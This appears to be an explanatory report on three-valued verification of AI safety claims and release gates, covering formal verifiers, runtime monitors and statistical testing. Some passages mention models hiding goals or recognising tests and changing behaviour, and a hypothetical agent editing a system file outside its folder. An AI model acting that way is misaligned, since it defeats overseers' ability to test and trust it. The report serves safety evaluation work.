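# Three-valued verification of claims about AI systems, and whether an undecided claim should block release

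## Claims, verdicts and release gates

Three-valued verification checks a claim and reports one of three results: the claim holds, it fails, or the check could not settle it. Logicians and software engineers have worked with the third result for decades. It has become a practical problem in AI because developers rely partly on claims about a system when deciding whether to release it, and some of the most important claims are the hardest to settle. Blocking every system with an undecided claim will hold back some harmless ones, but releasing them all will probably let a dangerous one through at some point.

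### What a claim is and who checks it

A claim is a statement about an AI system, its tests or its safeguards that someone relies on when deciding whether to release the system. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than that of formal verification, which seeks proof that a technical statement is true under certain assumptions. Most statements about AI systems can only be shown to be likely or unlikely. Brundage and colleagues also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

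The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates a test score from the judgment that a model is safe enough. A score such as 94% refusals on a set of harmful prompts becomes part of a safety claim when someone uses it to argue that the model may be released. That argument also needs the premise that 94% is enough, which no benchmark can establish.

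The verifier is whoever or whatever checks the claim, which may be the developer's staff, a government institute, an outside auditor, or a program that runs unattended. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a system. Running a benchmark is an evaluation. It becomes part of a verification when someone compares the score with a claim and a standard for accepting or rejecting it.

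The verifier should set the standards for accepting and rejecting a claim before seeing the results. The claim is *verified* if the evidence meets the standard for accepting it, *refuted* if the evidence meets the standard for rejecting it, and *undecided* if the evidence meets neither. Other terms for undecided are indeterminate, inconclusive, unknown and abstain. An undecided claim is *unverifiable* if nobody currently has a check that could settle it.

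Developers can assemble their claims into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases for AI have added some forms of argument. One, listed in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing.

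A release gate is the rule that turns verdicts into a decision to release, restrict, delay or block. A script may apply the rule, or people may apply it in a meeting. In the system card (the published test report) for its model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic writes that it deployed the model under a set of safeguards called the AI Safety Level 3 Standard, "informed by the testing". That phrase does not specify how much any single verdict counted.

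The evidence required at a gate depends on the decision being made there. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose decision-maker asks only whether to fund more work on a coding agent. The case's claim is therefore that RobotCorp could show the agent to be safe later, once the controls and the evidence exist. That may be enough to justify the funding, but it is far from enough to justify releasing the agent.

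### One release, four claims

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose chat model and wants to sell access to it. The decision depends on four claims.

| Claim | What would verify it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The released model is the one the testers examined. | Matching fingerprints of the two files, and matching settings | One mismatch |
| B. The model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests of a stated kind. | A low enough rate in a large, representative sample | A rate clearly above 1% in such a sample |
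| C. The model lacks the ability to give serious help with biological weapons. | Skilled, well-funded attempts to draw out such help, all of which fail | One demonstration of such help |
| D. The model does not pursue hidden goals. | No agreed standard | Clear evidence of one such goal |

A is easy to check because the check is a mechanical comparison. A program computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, for the file the testers used and for the file on the production servers. If the strings match, the files are the same for every practical purpose; otherwise, they differ. The instructions, filters and tools that surround the model need to be compared in the same way. The main problem is that the result can go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since AI systems change constantly.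 But rerunning the comparison takes very little effort.

Checking claim B requires counting, and the count may not settle it. If testers send 100 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, its true compliance rate could still be over the limit. A model that complies 2% of the time, twice the limit, would refuse all 100 about 13% of the time. More requests will reduce the uncertainty, provided that they resemble the kind stated in the claim.

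For C, the testers are trying to show that the model cannot give useful help. When a model fails to give such help, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. The second possibility is called under-elicitation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, lists it among the uncertainties for which developers should leave a safety margin.

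D has all the difficulties of C, and the model may also affect the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model with a hidden goal could then give testers the same answers as a model without one, so evidence for D tends to depend on further claims. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which argues by numbered claims, accompanies its alignment assessment with a separate claim that the model is unable to undermine that assessment. If the separate claim failed, the assessment would be much weaker evidence.

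Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a highest assurance level at which auditors could rule out material deception by the company they audit, but say that this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors therefore cannot yet rule out such deception even by people, though they can interview a company's staff and read its records.

### Truth, evidence and decision

Whether C is true, what the evidence shows about C, and what the developer should do are different questions. The statistician Royall drew a similar distinction for scientific data. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) paraphrases him as saying that a researcher should ask what the data show, what to believe now, and what to do now, and that these questions are "distinct, but not entirely independent". Belief depends partly on what a person thought before seeing the data, so someone who knows that the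 chat model is small and weak may reasonably think C is probable while agreeing that the tests left it undecided.

An undecided verdict describes the evidence. On the day of release, the model either has the ability or lacks it, whatever the testers found. *Causality, Bell's theorem, and Ontic Definiteness* (2011), a paper on physics and logic, uses "indefinite" for a third truth value in the world itself and "unknown" for a gap in knowledge. Undecided verdicts are "unknown" in this sense. However, if nobody has said what counts as "serious help", C may have no definite truth value until somebody does. This is a defect in the claim, which can be fixed by rewriting it.

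Several recent designs for automated checkers make the same distinction. They are preprints from 2026, so they show how designers use the third verdict but provide little evidence of how well it works in practice. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), on applying rules to cases, marks a condition as not satisfied only when the evidence supports its negation, and as unknown when the evidence is insufficient either way. A separate function then combines these states into an answer. *EPOCH* (2026), on automated search for discoveries, keeps a candidate pending if an infrastructure fault prevents a required check, because the fault is not evidence about whether the candidate is correct. A server crash during the testing of B would likewise leave B's verdict unchanged.

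The verdicts "verified" and "refuted" also describe the evidence, and a verifier can wrongly return either one. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) gives an example from audits of record systems. The audit checks whether a system's declared rule for treating two records as the same thing matches the rule it applies. A system can pass the audit and later fail it after someone adds to the history of changes, even though the system and the records already examined have not changed.

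A verdict also depends on who is checking the claim. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (2023), a study in logic, gives an extreme example, the statement "this is so, and Ann does not know it". Ann can never know that statement, because knowing the first half would make the second half false, but Bob may know it. Less extreme differences between verifiers are common in AI. The developer can settle claim A in a minute, while an outsider with no access to the files cannot settle it at all.

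### Finding no danger and finding safety

A developer's statements "we found no danger" and "we found that there is no danger" sound similar. Both are false if experts have obtained real help with a biological weapon from the model, and both are true if the evidence meets the standard for accepting C. When C is undecided, only the first is true, because the developer has found neither danger nor safety. A release gate that requires only the first statement therefore allows release whenever C is undecided, even if the developer ran no tests.

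Under the European Commission's code, developers that sign will proceed "only" if they have determined the risks to be acceptable. If the risks are "not determined to be acceptable", they must take measures before going ahead, such as withholding the model, restricting its release, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again. This applies both to risks the developer has judged too high and to risks it could not judge. If the drafters had written "determined to be unacceptable" instead, the rule would have let developers proceed in every undecided case. The rule is less strict than it looks, though, because each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable.

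A dispute over Claude Opus 4.6 involves the weaker sentence, applied to claim D. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, objects that Anthropic used the model on its own evaluation infrastructure and then took comfort from having "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The post calls this circular. The sentence can be accurate as a report of what the testers found. The objection has force against anyone who reads it as a finding that no such goals exist, and its force depends on how far the model could have distorted the tests, which Anthropic addresses in a separate claim.

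Some apparent disagreements over what "undecided" covers also come from wording. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents, the gate may report that it could form no opinion only in a few listed situations. An empty piece of work is not one of them, because "there was nothing to check" counts as an answer. For the chat model, an empty test report refutes the claim that the developer has completed the tests for B, but leaves B itself undecided. A gate can sensibly depend on both claims, as long as nobody confuses them.

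The standard of proof also affects whether a claim is refuted or undecided. *FinVerify* (2026), which checks the claims of financial AI agents, rejects a claim only when a deterministic check fails. When a learned model reports a failure, the gate abstains. If a developer adopted this rule for B and used a language model to grade the answers, some refuted verdicts would become undecided even though the answers were the same.

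### Errors, defaults and the question of what to do

A *false release* is the release of a system whose safety claim is false, and a *false block* is the blocking of a system whose safety claim is true. Both depend on whether the claim is actually true, so nobody can identify an error from the verdict alone. Some undecided claims will be true and others false. A gate that blocks every system with an undecided claim makes no false releases among them, but it falsely blocks every system whose claim is true. Releasing them all has the opposite effect.

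Engineers call a gate *fail-closed* if it blocks release when a check gives no answer, and *fail-open* if it allows release. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system that drafts opinions on labour law, has a fail-closed gate. It looks for a cut-off score that keeps the expected rate of wrongly accepted claims under a set limit, and rejects every claim if there is no such score. The formula adds 1/(n+1) to the estimated error, where n is the number of claims in the calibration data. With a limit of 5%, a gate calibrated on fewer than 19 claims must therefore reject everything, even if the estimated error is zero. The rejected claims may all be true, because the gate rejects them for lack of calibration data.

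A *soft pass* lets a release go ahead on an undecided claim, with or without a recorded warning. It can happen automatically, through a fail-open gate, or because a manager chooses it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) warns that undecided verdicts may cluster in rarely used parts of a system, so that repeated soft passes leave failures affecting a few users unexamined. The paper recommends a ledger with a separate entry for each claim instead of one overall pass or fail. For the chat model, such a ledger might show claims A and B as verified and C and D as undecided.

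The gate could treat an undecided claim as a failure and block the model until somebody verifies C and D. This fits the view in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed. The gate could instead give a soft pass, which means releasing the model to everyone, perhaps with a note that nobody could settle C and D.

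The remaining option is *restricted release*, in which the developer limits users or functions, or adds safeguards, as if the undecided danger were real. Restrictions are fairly easy to choose for C, where the developer could block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens from everyone except vetted laboratories. They are harder to choose for D, because a developer that does not know whether the model has a hidden goal also does not know what the goal would be, or which restrictions would hinder it.

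## Undecided results in formal verification and monitoring

For claims C and D, people have to judge whether the evidence leaves the claim undecided. Two fields of computer science have an exact rule for this judgement. In neural network verification, researchers try to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. In runtime verification, they build monitors, which are programs that check a running system's behaviour against a written property. The systems in both fields are usually much simpler than a chat model, but they show clearly where an undecided verdict comes from and what people running a gate can infer from it.

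### Proofs, counterexamples and unknowns

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have. For example, the network might classify handwritten digits, and the set might contain every picture that differs from a given picture of a 7 by at most a small amount in each pixel. The property is that the network labels them all as 7. The set has too many pictures to test one by one, so the verifier has to reason about all of them at once.

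A verifier may prove that a property holds for every input in a given set, or find a counterexample, an input in the set for which the property fails. Otherwise it reports "unknown" or runs out of time. A verifier is *sound* if its proofs and counterexamples are always correct, and *complete* if it always finds one or the other given enough time.

A very small network shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. The network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). This is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 1.5. A simple verifier works out the range of each term separately. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so their sum must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, and a search for a counterexample will find nothing because none exists. The verifier therefore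 has to report "unknown", even though the property is true.

Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is always 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is always 0 and the sum is again at most 1, so the property is proved. This method is called branch and bound. It can be very slow, because a real network has thousands of such terms and each one can double the number of cases.

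The number of undecided results can depend heavily on the verification method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 tasks on networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates ranges without splitting, settled 92 of them. Three tools that use branch and bound settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per task, so SuperSimple's 94 unknowns came from its method.

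More computing time does not always settle whether a property holds. Ladner and colleagues also describe six image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. The strongest verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks on these classifiers and ran out of time on 2,994. On one classifier, it failed to finish about 14% of the tasks. These properties are undecided, but a longer run or a better method might settle them, so it would be premature to call them unverifiable.

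A tool can avoid many unknowns by giving up soundness. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and treats the range it finds as the full range. If that range contains no violation, it reports a proof. The true range may be wider, and SobolBox's own description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Reviewers who accepted them as proofs at a release gate would be giving a soft pass without knowing it.

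### How VNN-COMP scores an unknown

Eleven teams submitted tools to the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and gives zero for unknowns, timeouts and crashes.

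Under these scoring rules, an answer with probability p of being correct earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%, so a tool should abstain if its answer is only 90% likely to be correct. The rules penalize both kinds of error equally, although at a release gate a false proof of safety would lead to a false release and a false counterexample would lead to a false block.

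The penalty for wrong answers affected the 2026 results. In one group of 60 tasks, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, for 440 points. Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and left the other seven undecided, for 530. The effect was larger on 1,080 tasks about small networks that classify sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. NeuralSAT got 963 right and 86 wrong, and finished with −3,270 points. SobolBox found only 203 counterexamples, made no errors, and scored 2,030.

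The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply its counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample in moments, whereas checking a proof can be very difficult. But a false proof goes unpenalised unless another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 tasks with vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, a tool named ACT reported 200 proofs, while the next best reported 123. ACT may have been better at these tasks. However, the task designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the tasks may fail to expose unsound tools.

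*SoundnessBench* (2024) deals with this problem by training networks to contain counterexamples that are hard to find. It plants 206 of them, so any proof that covers one of those inputs is known to be false. The 60 tasks on which Vibecheck beat α,β-CROWN come from a 2026 test set inspired by this work. Other kinds of verifier, including human auditors, could be tested the same way, by giving them some claims known to be false and counting how many they accept.

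Even formal verification needs a convention for separating refuted properties from unsettled ones, because computers round numbers and two programs running the same network can disagree about an output very close to the limit. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, under which a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The 2026 rules created a separate category for counterexamples that work only if the output is allowed to miss the limit by up to 0.0001. These earn full points, but the organisers do not use them to penalise a rival's proof.

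These results provide little evidence about whether a developer could verify a chat model this way. The largest network in the main part of the competition has 138 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chat model. The property also has to be a mathematical statement about inputs and outputs. Nobody has written "serious help with biological weapons" in that form, so a verifier could not check claim C even if it could handle the network.

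### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses sampling instead of calculating ranges, so it can handle larger networks. The verifier adds Gaussian noise to each of many copies of a picture and has the network classify them. The most common label becomes the answer. The verifier then calculates a lower bound p on the probability that a new noisy copy would get the same label.

If p is above one half, the majority label is guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the picture smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures. If p is one half or less, the verifier abstains.

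Suppose that 55 of 100 noisy copies get the label "stop sign". The 95% lower confidence bound on that label's probability, p, is about 0.46, so the verifier abstains. If 550 of 1,000 copies get the label, p rises to about 0.52 and the verifier can give a guarantee, although only for changes smaller than about 0.06σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The vote share is the same in both cases, so the verifier abstained because it had too few samples. Unlike a proof about the original network, the guarantee applies to the majority vote, and sampling error can make it wrong up to 5% of the time.

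### What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

Monitors face a different difficulty because they check a run before it is over. Engineers usually write the property in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, but a monitor has access only to the beginning of one.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a three-valued version, LTL₃, to deal with this. As Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, restates the definition, the verdict on a property φ after an observed run u is:

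- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- undecided, otherwise.

A verdict of true or false is therefore final. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) argues that "undecided" is best understood as the absence of a truth value rather than as a third one. It also gives an example in which the verdicts on two parts do not determine the verdict on the whole. Before a run starts, "the lamp will be on at some point" and "the lamp will be off at some point" are both undecided, but at least one of them is already certain to come true.

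The table tracks two claims about a file-editing AI agent across five events: "the agent never writes outside its folder" and "the agent eventually runs the tests".

| Event | Never writes outside its folder | Eventually runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads a file | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2. Writes a draft inside the folder | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3. Runs the tests | Undecided | True |
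| 4. Changes a system file outside the folder | False | True |
| 5. Restores the system file | False | True |

After event 3, the agent has done nothing wrong, but the claim about its folder is still undecided because the next event could break it. Event 4 breaks it, and restoring the file cannot change that. If the agent had behaved well for a million events, the verdict would still be undecided, because a finite log can refute a claim that something never happens but cannot confirm it. A single event can confirm a claim that something eventually happens, but no finite log can refute it.

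To build the monitor, a program translates the property into two automata, machines that move between a finite number of states as they read events. One recognises the runs that could still satisfy the property, and the other recognises those that could still violate it. If both recognise the current run, the verdict is undecided. The resulting monitor can be very simple. For the folder claim, it needs only two states, "undecided" and "false", and can never return "true".

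One way around this limit is to narrow the claim. For example, "The agent did not write outside its folder during Tuesday's test" covers a run that has ended, so a complete log can confirm it. To rely on this result for release, a developer also needs an argument that the agent will behave in use as it did in the test.

The other option is to examine the mechanism as well as the behaviour, which can sometimes confirm a "never" claim that finite observations cannot. LTL₃ treats every continuation as possible, including ones the system could never produce. If the operating system blocks all writes outside the folder, and somebody has verified that the block works, the claim that the agent never writes there may be true for reasons that do not appear in any log of its actions. The proofs in VNN-COMP work similarly, covering infinitely many inputs without observing the network's output for each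 one.

A refutation also depends on the monitor receiving the right events. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat a missing observation as proof that the thing did not happen. In one of their examples, a simulated rover inspects a nuclear site and should return to base only if it detects gamma radiation. If the log shows a return but no gamma reading, the monitor reports a violation, even though the rover might have been right to return if its sensor had failed. Ferrando and Malvone propose recording "gamma present" and "gamma absent" as separate observations, so that the monitor can detect when it has neither. The folder monitor could instead miss a violation, leaving the claim undecided after the agent has already broken it, if it records writes made with the agent's editing tool but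 not those made from the command line.

### Monitorability and "presumably true"

A monitor can never reach a final verdict on some properties. In runtime verification, a property is *monitorable* if a finite run can prove or disprove it. The folder claim is monitorable, since one bad write would disprove it. "The agent contacts its supervisor infinitely often" is not monitorable, because any finite log could be followed by endless contacts or by none. In this report's terms, that claim is unverifiable for anyone whose only evidence is a log.

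"Every request is eventually granted" has the same defect, because a grant can always come later. Adding a time limit fixes this. If the claim is that every request is granted within ten steps, a request that has waited eleven steps refutes it. Developers can often repair claims about AI systems in the same way, by replacing "eventually" with a deadline.

Undecided verdicts are common even for monitorable properties. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) calls this the main disadvantage of the three-valued approach. Some of these verdicts result from using a faster evaluation method. The paper describes one that is sound but incomplete, like the simple neural-network verifier. Its final verdicts always agree with LTL₃'s, but before a run begins it returns "undecided" for "p or not p", which is true whatever happens.

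A four-valued refinement called RV-LTL keeps "true" and "false" and splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. An "always" claim is presumably true if nothing has broken it yet, and an "eventually" claim is presumably false if the event has not happened yet. After event 2 in the table, the folder claim is presumably true, and the claim about running the tests is presumably false.

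This gives a soft pass a formal meaning. A gate could allow a release on "presumably true" and hold it on "presumably false". The distinction is useful for claims such as "every request is eventually granted", because it separates runs with ungranted requests from runs without any.

RV-LTL's "presumably true" verdict adds almost nothing for "never" claims. The folder claim gets the same verdict after one harmless event as after a million, because RV-LTL does not count events, and "presumably" does not stand for any probability. A gate that accepts "presumably true" for a "never" claim is fail-open for that claim, since it passes every system that has not yet been observed violating it.

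Bartocci and colleagues use the earlier part of a run to judge a request that is still open when the log ends. They compare two runs in which each request should eventually get a grant. In the first, one request waits two steps for its grant, and a second has been waiting for three steps when the log ends. In the other, two requests each wait two steps, and a third arrives just as the log ends. Under RV-LTL, both runs are presumably false because both end with an open request. Their method compares the open request's wait with the longest earlier wait, so only the first run is presumably false. This is closer to how an engineer would read the logs, but it assumes that the system will go on behaving as it has, and a model that can recognise a test might not.

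### Scoring a verifier that may abstain

A verifier that abstains on every claim never makes an error, so its error rate alone is not enough to judge it by, and counting only correct answers rewards guessing. The simplest remedy is to report both the share of claims the verifier decides and its error rate on those claims. The table gives both for five VNN-COMP tools, calculated from the counts that Ladner and colleagues published for the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition.

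| Tool | Share decided | Known errors among decided tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 93.8% | 0.03% (1 of 3,165) |
| Vibecheck | 92.1% | None |
| NeuralSAT | 81.0% | 3.4% (94 of 2,731) |
| PyRAT | 79.4% | None |
| SuperSimple | 46.4% | 0.9% (14 of 1,565) |

NeuralSAT decided slightly more tasks than PyRAT, but its errors make PyRAT the safer choice for a release gate. Choosing between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck is harder, since it depends on whether about 60 more answers are worth one more error. The error counts include only known errors, because a false proof that no other tool exposed would count as correct.

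The verifier should also set its rule for abstaining in advance. Otherwise, it could lower its error rate by reclassifying mistakes as abstentions. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, a preprint from the company Blossom AI, applied a preset rule in a simulation. Its checks had enough data to assess 55 of 72 parts of the simulated system, and one of the 55 dropped out later. The paper reports these abstentions separately from false alarms, and it found no false alarms in 20 components. With so few components, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

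A verifier's error rate on the claims it decides does not apply to the claims it leaves undecided. Verifiers tend to abstain on the hardest claims, so a tool that is right 99% of the time when it answers may do much worse if it had to guess. A developer therefore cannot justify a soft pass by citing the verifier's record on decided claims.

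## Undecided results from testing

Testers have to use a sample to check claim B, that a chat model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests of a stated kind. The sample gives them a range of plausible rates, not an exact rate. The claim is supported if the whole range is below 1%, refuted if the whole range is above 1%, and undecided if the range includes 1%.

### Three verdicts from one sample

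Statisticians mark the ends of the range with confidence bounds. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. The lower bound is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would occur only 5% of the time. The claim is then:

- verified, if the upper bound lies below the limit;
- refuted, if the lower bound lies above the limit;
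- undecided, otherwise.

ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard for checking products against specifications, has the same three outcomes. It allows a declaration of conformity only if the whole uncertainty interval lies inside the permitted region. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive, and the standard has no rules for handling it.

The table applies the rule to claim B after 300 independent tests.

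| Harmful answers in 300 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict on a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | Verified |
| 2 | 0.12% | 2.08% | Undecided |
| 6 | 0.87% | 3.91% | Undecided |
| 8 | 1.33% | 4.76% | Refuted |

Seven harmful answers would refute the claim, and one to six would leave it undecided. Two harmful answers in 300 is a rate of 0.67%, so a tester who compared only the observed rate with the limit would pass the model, even though the upper bound is about twice the limit.

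This rule keeps both kinds of error rare. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is exactly at the 1% limit has a 4.9% chance of giving none in the test, and a worse model has a smaller chance. A model under the limit has at most a 3.3% chance of giving seven or more. But many good models get an undecided verdict. A model with a true rate of 0.5% will give at least one harmful answer in about 78% of samples of this size, and a model at 0.1% will do so in about 26%.

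These percentages describe how often the procedure makes errors. They do not mean that a verified claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how many of the models under test have harm rates above the limit. For example, if every model exceeded the limit, every verified claim would be false.

Running more tests narrows the range. A sample of 628 would verify claim B if it contained no more than two harmful answers. But the closer the true rate is to the limit, the more tests it takes to decide the claim. A model with a true rate of 0.9% would need about 27,000 tests to have an even chance of a verified verdict, so some verdicts will remain undecided after any reasonable amount of testing.

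### The rule of three

The upper bound after a clean run is easy to derive. If the true harm rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". If 300 tests all pass, the bound is about 1%, and if 3,000 all pass, it is about 0.1%.

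A limit of 1% may be much too high for a severe harm. If users sent a million requests of the dangerous kind, a model at the limit would comply with 10,000 of them. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow ten, but verifying it takes about 300,000 independent tests with no harmful answers, or about 474,000 with one. A program can send that many prompts, but a specialist who had to spend an hour on each of 300,000 tests would need about 150 years of full-time work.

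### How much evidence a clean run carries

The rule of three gives the range of harm rates that remain plausible after a clean run. In the single-author preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean run should change someone's mind. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check the central results by hand, but the harm rates in the examples are assumed.

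Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model has an elevated harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction. Most of the examples set r at one half. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. For a clean run of n tests it is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

After the test, a person should multiply their earlier odds of the elevated rate by Λ. A Λ of 1 is no evidence, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur expresses Λ in bits, where each bit halves the odds of the elevated rate.

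The next table gives the figures for 520 clean prompts, which is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests. The last column assumes that someone considered the two rates equally likely before testing.

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Evidence from a clean run | Remaining probability of the elevated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.375 bits | 43.5% |
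| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.004 bits | 49.9% |

The same clean run is strong evidence about a common harm but almost worthless as evidence about a rare one. This is partly because Kaur compares each rate with half of itself, and rates that close are hard to tell apart. Changing the comparison makes only a modest difference, since a clean run would still provide only 0.75 bits of evidence if a compliance rate of 0.1% were compared with a rate of zero.

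Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the most that any single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean run that uses the whole budget reaches the ceiling for safety. Relabelling or regrouping the results afterwards cannot raise that ceiling, because doing so adds no information about the model.

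Two theorems follow. Suppose that the budget allows at most N independent tests, and that a clean run counts as informative only if it multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by τ or less. The boundary is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

The first theorem is that if p is above p_min, some number of clean tests within the budget will be informative. The second is that if p is below p_min, no number within the budget will be, however varied the prompts are. With a budget of 100,000 tests and r at one half, p_min is about 1 in 72,000 for halving the odds and about 1 in 11,000 for cutting them a hundredfold. How small τ should be depends on the prior odds and on how much harm a false release or a false block would do.

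The two theorems are the same formula read in opposite directions. Despite the word "impossibility" in its title, the second applies only to a chosen budget and standard and a fixed way of grading answers. Using a stricter grader that also counts borderline answers will give a higher rate, which may move the harm above the boundary. The developer would then have evidence about borderline answers, but would need a further argument to connect them to the severe ones.

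Kaur also finds that a clean run can carry more evidence than a run with a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the clean run carries 3.8 bits and the run with one harmful answer carries 2.8. Both results favour the acceptable rate, because a model at 1% would give about five harmful answers. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, a single harmful answer favours the elevated rate, and its 0.625 bits outweigh the clean run's 0.375.

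A run of ordinary prompts that elicits no dangerous help provides almost no evidence about claim C, which concerns the ability to help with biological weapons. Skilled testers can learn more by adapting each attempt to the last answer. Kaur extends the formula to cover this kind of testing, using the chance that a whole campaign of attempts succeeds against a dangerous model and the chance that it appears to succeed against a safe one.

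If those chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts for a harm at 0.1%. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns provide only 2.9 bits in total, because the method appears to succeed almost as often on models without the ability as on models with it. These figures are invented. To estimate the first chance, testers have to try the method on a model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests.

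### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts, without running a model on them. The audit assumes the same harm rates for every suite, so its results depend only on the number of prompts and don't measure the suites' quality.

At a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of false verification from a clean run under 5%. Seven of the eight suites are large enough. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight has that many. A model with that rate would produce a clean run 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. A clean run on AdvBench still supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about 1 in 174, and Kaur recommends that developers report this figure instead of writing that they saw no harmful answers.

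Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the old one. This takes more data than showing that one model's rate is under a limit, so a suite can be big enough to verify claim B but far too small to compare two versions of a model. If the old model's rate is 1% and the new one's is 0.5%, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, has a 59% chance. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to reach 80%.

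Even the favourable results need careful interpretation, because the suites measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts that Kaur counts are safe requests, which test whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Neither suite could verify claim B, however many items it had. Kaur defends putting all eight suites on one scale by arguing that people cite them all to support the same sort of deployment claim.

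### When the assumptions fail

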